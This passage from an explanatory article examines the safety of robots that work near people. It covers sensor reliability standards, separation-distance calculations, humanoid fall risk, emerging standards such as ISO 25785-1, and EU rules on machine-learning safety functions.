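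By the rule of three, confirming the limit by testing one sensor would take about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Manufacturers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, and they design the system so that a single fault doesn't disable it. A typical design has two channels that check each other. If a cable breaks or a light curtain fails its self-test, the machine stops.

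This figure covers breakdowns but not the chance that a working sensor fails to detect someone, so IEC 61496-3, a standard for laser scanners, sets a separate requirement for that. The scanner must have a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of detecting a black test piece that reflects only 1.8% of the light. That allows about three misses in ten million. Engineers can make a good case that a scanner meets this limit because detection depends mainly on how much light returns compared with the background noise. A dark object at the far edge of the field is close to the worst case, so anything brighter or nearer should be easier to detect.

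No one knows a learned classifier's worst case. In the clothing tests, the Honda slowed under street lights for a mannequin in black but not for one with reflective strips, which return far more light. Passing a test with one difficult outfit therefore doesn't show that the others are safe.

Without a worst case to test, the tester has to rely on a large number of trials. Confirming a miss rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 10 million independent encounters without a miss. The research detectors tested on street photographs missed adults roughly 800,000 times as often as the scanner's limit allows. A modern factory system should do much better, but it would have a very large gap to close.

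Self-testing doesn't help much either. When a network misses a person, no part has broken, and its output may be the same as for an empty aisle. Running two copies would catch a faulty processor, but both copies would miss the same person. Two different networks would be better, though they could still miss the same people if they were trained on similar pictures. The manufacturer also has to repeat the tests after retraining, because the new network may miss people the old one detected.

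### How far away the robot has to stop

A robot can work without a fence if it always stops before a person reaches it. The minimum distance comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, which ISO incorporated into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. In simplified form, it is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches and v_r is the speed at which the robot moves towards them. T_r is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while stopping. C combines allowances for how far a person can reach into the protected area before the sensor responds, for error in the person's measured position, and for error in the robot's measured position.

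Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances add up to 0.30 metres.

- Distance the person walks: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- Distance the robot travels while braking: 0.15 m
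- Allowances: 0.30 m

The total is 1.19 metres, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is at least that far away. A slower detector increases this distance because the person and the robot keep moving while the detector processes the images. Each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres.

| Reaction time | Separation distance | Area of a circle with that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.19 m | 4.4 m² |
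| 0.3 s | 1.71 m | 9.2 m² |
| 0.5 s | 2.23 m | 15.6 m² |
| 1.0 s | 3.53 m | 39.1 m² |

A camera system that takes ten pictures a second and waits until five of them give the same result takes about half a second to react, so it needs more than three times as much floor space as the system in the example. The obstacle detector SAFe took 7.7 seconds to process one image. With that delay, the required distance would be about 21 metres, which is longer than many workshops.

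The allowance for reaching also depends on the sensor. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a companion standard, adds 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm for a light curtain that can detect an object 30 mm wide. For a coarser sensor that might miss a hand, it adds 850 mm, about the length of an arm. If the allowances in the example included 0.13 metres for reaching, switching to the coarser sensor would increase the total from 1.19 to 1.91 metres. A network that reliably detects bodies but sometimes misses an outstretched arm would need a similar margin.

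The formula assumes that people walk. If someone ran towards the robot at 3 metres per second, it would need 1.75 metres, so the 1.19 metres would not protect them. If the robot in the example moved at half the speed and braked equally hard, it would need only about 0.79 metres. It can therefore keep working slowly as someone approaches, and stop only if they come closer.

At least one fast industrial arm now operates without a fence and doesn't need to recognise a person to stop. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, had received certification to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety functions rated PL d. The claim to be first comes from the company itself, but a subsidiary of the testing company SGS issued the certificate. The arm uses "range-based object detection", which measures how far away things are. The announcement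 advertises the arm's AI, but measuring distance doesn't require classifying anything as a person.

### Robots that may fall when the power goes off

The protected area around a mobile robot has to move with it, and a sensor that scans the floor may not protect people from parts higher up. In December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a worker at an American bottling plant and killed him. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (eLCOSH, 2018) reports that loose strips of plastic from pallet wrapping often obstructed the vehicle's sensors. Each time a vehicle stops for plastic, somebody has to walk up to it and clear the plastic away. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) points out that robots that share a space with people may pose different hazards from robots in cages.

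After a fixed robot arm stops, the controller can cut its power, and brakes hold the joints in place. Cutting power to a two-legged robot can make it fall over, because it needs power to keep its balance.

Digit 5, a humanoid robot that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at

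√(3 × g × height) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) = 7.3 metres per second

or about 16 mph. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees and land more slowly. But someone standing 1.19 metres away, the safe distance in the earlier example, could still be underneath it.

Agility wants to avoid this by having the robot respond in stages. It can move around a person or stand still to let them pass, and if someone comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the system detects. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that he wouldn't say exactly which sensors the robot uses, only that there are several vision-based types.

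Sitting down is a sensible alternative to falling, but it takes time. If it took one second (an invented figure) instead of the 0.3 seconds in the example, a walking person would cover another 1.12 metres and the separation distance would rise to 2.31 metres. The robot therefore has to detect people earlier than a fixed arm does. It also needs enough power and control to sit down, so a dead battery or a broken leg joint could still make it fall.

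According to techAU, Digit 5 uses AI and several sensors to detect people, while a separate safety controller triggers the response when someone gets too close. If the controller has its own rated distance sensor, it can stop the robot even when the AI misses a person, but if it only acts on the AI's detections, it will miss the same people. It is unclear from the published descriptions which design Digit 5 uses. The robot isn't yet on sale, and no independent test results are available.

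### Why a home is harder than a factory

A factory operator can train staff, mark the floor and keep visitors out, but a robot in a home has to work around whoever is there. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, who warns about children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid robots are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting data from failures. His company would benefit if robot makers bought more data, but the difficulties he lists also caused errors in the wildlife cameras and cars.

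A robot that kept 1.19 metres away from every person and animal would be of little use in most homes. Many hallways are narrower than that, and a cat could stop the robot just by lying next to it. The robot may also have to touch people on purpose, to hand them a cup or help them stand up.

The owner or the manufacturer may then want the robot to ignore pets. But a robot that keeps moving near cats, like a car that doesn't brake for dogs, may not stop for a crawling child it misclassifies as an animal.

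Koetsier also relays the argument that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. That's true, but it is a reason to keep collision avoidance as the last layer of protection, because earlier layers sometimes fail, as they did in the Uber crash.

### Robot standards in late 2026

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the finished installation, including fences and sensors. SGS, which certifies robots, notes that the new edition has cybersecurity requirements, such as access control and secure software updates. These matter for physical safety because an intruder who can change a robot's settings might be able to shrink its protected area.

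According to a proposal published by BSI, the standard doesn't cover the risks of a robot that walks around, and two other standards don't fill the gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that need active control to stay upright, and ISO 13482, for robots that assist people, doesn't cover factories.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO. In September it was still under committee review, and ISO's member countries were due to vote on it afterwards. An official at A3, the American automation association, expects publication in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026.

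The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid robot in a home. It also covers only the robot, leaving requirements for the whole installation to a second part.

Some products will probably arrive before the standard. Agility plans to give selected customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it more widely by the end of that year. A company can build a safety case without a dedicated standard, and Velagapudi says Agility is doing so. But buyers will find that case harder to judge without an agreed list of hazards and tests.

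China already has more than 400 humanoid robot models and is also trying to make its standards catch up. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for testing and safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a similar delay in research, which focuses more on physical safety than on standards.

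### The EU's rules for learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike a standard, it is binding law. It covers machines for homes as well as factories, so it applies to many robots that ISO 25785-1 leaves out.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of similar safety systems built into a machine. This applies even when the manufacturer follows a published standard.

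A person detector that keeps learning after the sale and can stop the robot clearly falls under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, because "self-evolving" can be interpreted in different ways. Freezing a network makes it easier to test, but doesn't show which people it will miss.

The regulation also forbids such systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that the machine can be corrected at any time. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. After an accident like the one in Goseong, these records could help establish whether the software had labelled the victim as a box or had no label for him.

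The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work inside a protected enclosure or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Because it lists all three together, a manufacturer could comply by using a sensor that detects solid objects without identifying them. If the manufacturer used a rated distance sensor for the emergency stop, and the learned detector only for smoother driving, it might also avoid the independent assessment of a learned safety function.

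### Adding a learned detector without relying on it

A learned detector can still make a robot safer. It can recognise someone 10 metres away and slow the robot long before they reach the protected area, which gives a humanoid time to sit down instead of stopping abruptly. It may also detect people a shin-height scanner misses, such as someone leaning over a table into the robot's path.

A robot that slows down early and rarely has to stop can also improve safety indirectly. Workers who lose time to needless stops have a reason to bypass the sensor or leave a gap in the fence.

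The benefit of a learned detector depends on what it can change. Suppose a scanner fails to stop the robot once in a million approaches, and a learned detector misses one person in 100 (both figures are invented).

- If either device can stop the robot and their errors are independent, both fail in one approach in 100 million.
- If the learned detector can cancel the scanner's stop whenever it finds no person, the robot fails to stop in about one approach in 100.

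The second design is about 10,000 times worse than the scanner alone, even though it has an extra sensor. A developer can avoid this by letting the learned detector make the robot more cautious but never less. The detector will cause some false alarms, so it is better for a detection to slow the robot than to stop it. The calculation for the first design is optimistic, because a stack of boxes may hide a person from both devices.

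This rule is practical in a warehouse, where the robot can usually wait for a person to pass. It's much harder to follow in a home, because a robot that helps someone out of bed has to let that person inside its protected area. Making the robot light and slow would reduce the harm from any contact, as limiting bump force does for a lawnmower. A 30 kg robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has about one-seventeenth of the kinetic energy of a 129 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second. But even a light robot can spill boiling water on a crawling child, so a manufacturer would also need to restrict what the robot carries when anything is moving near its feet.
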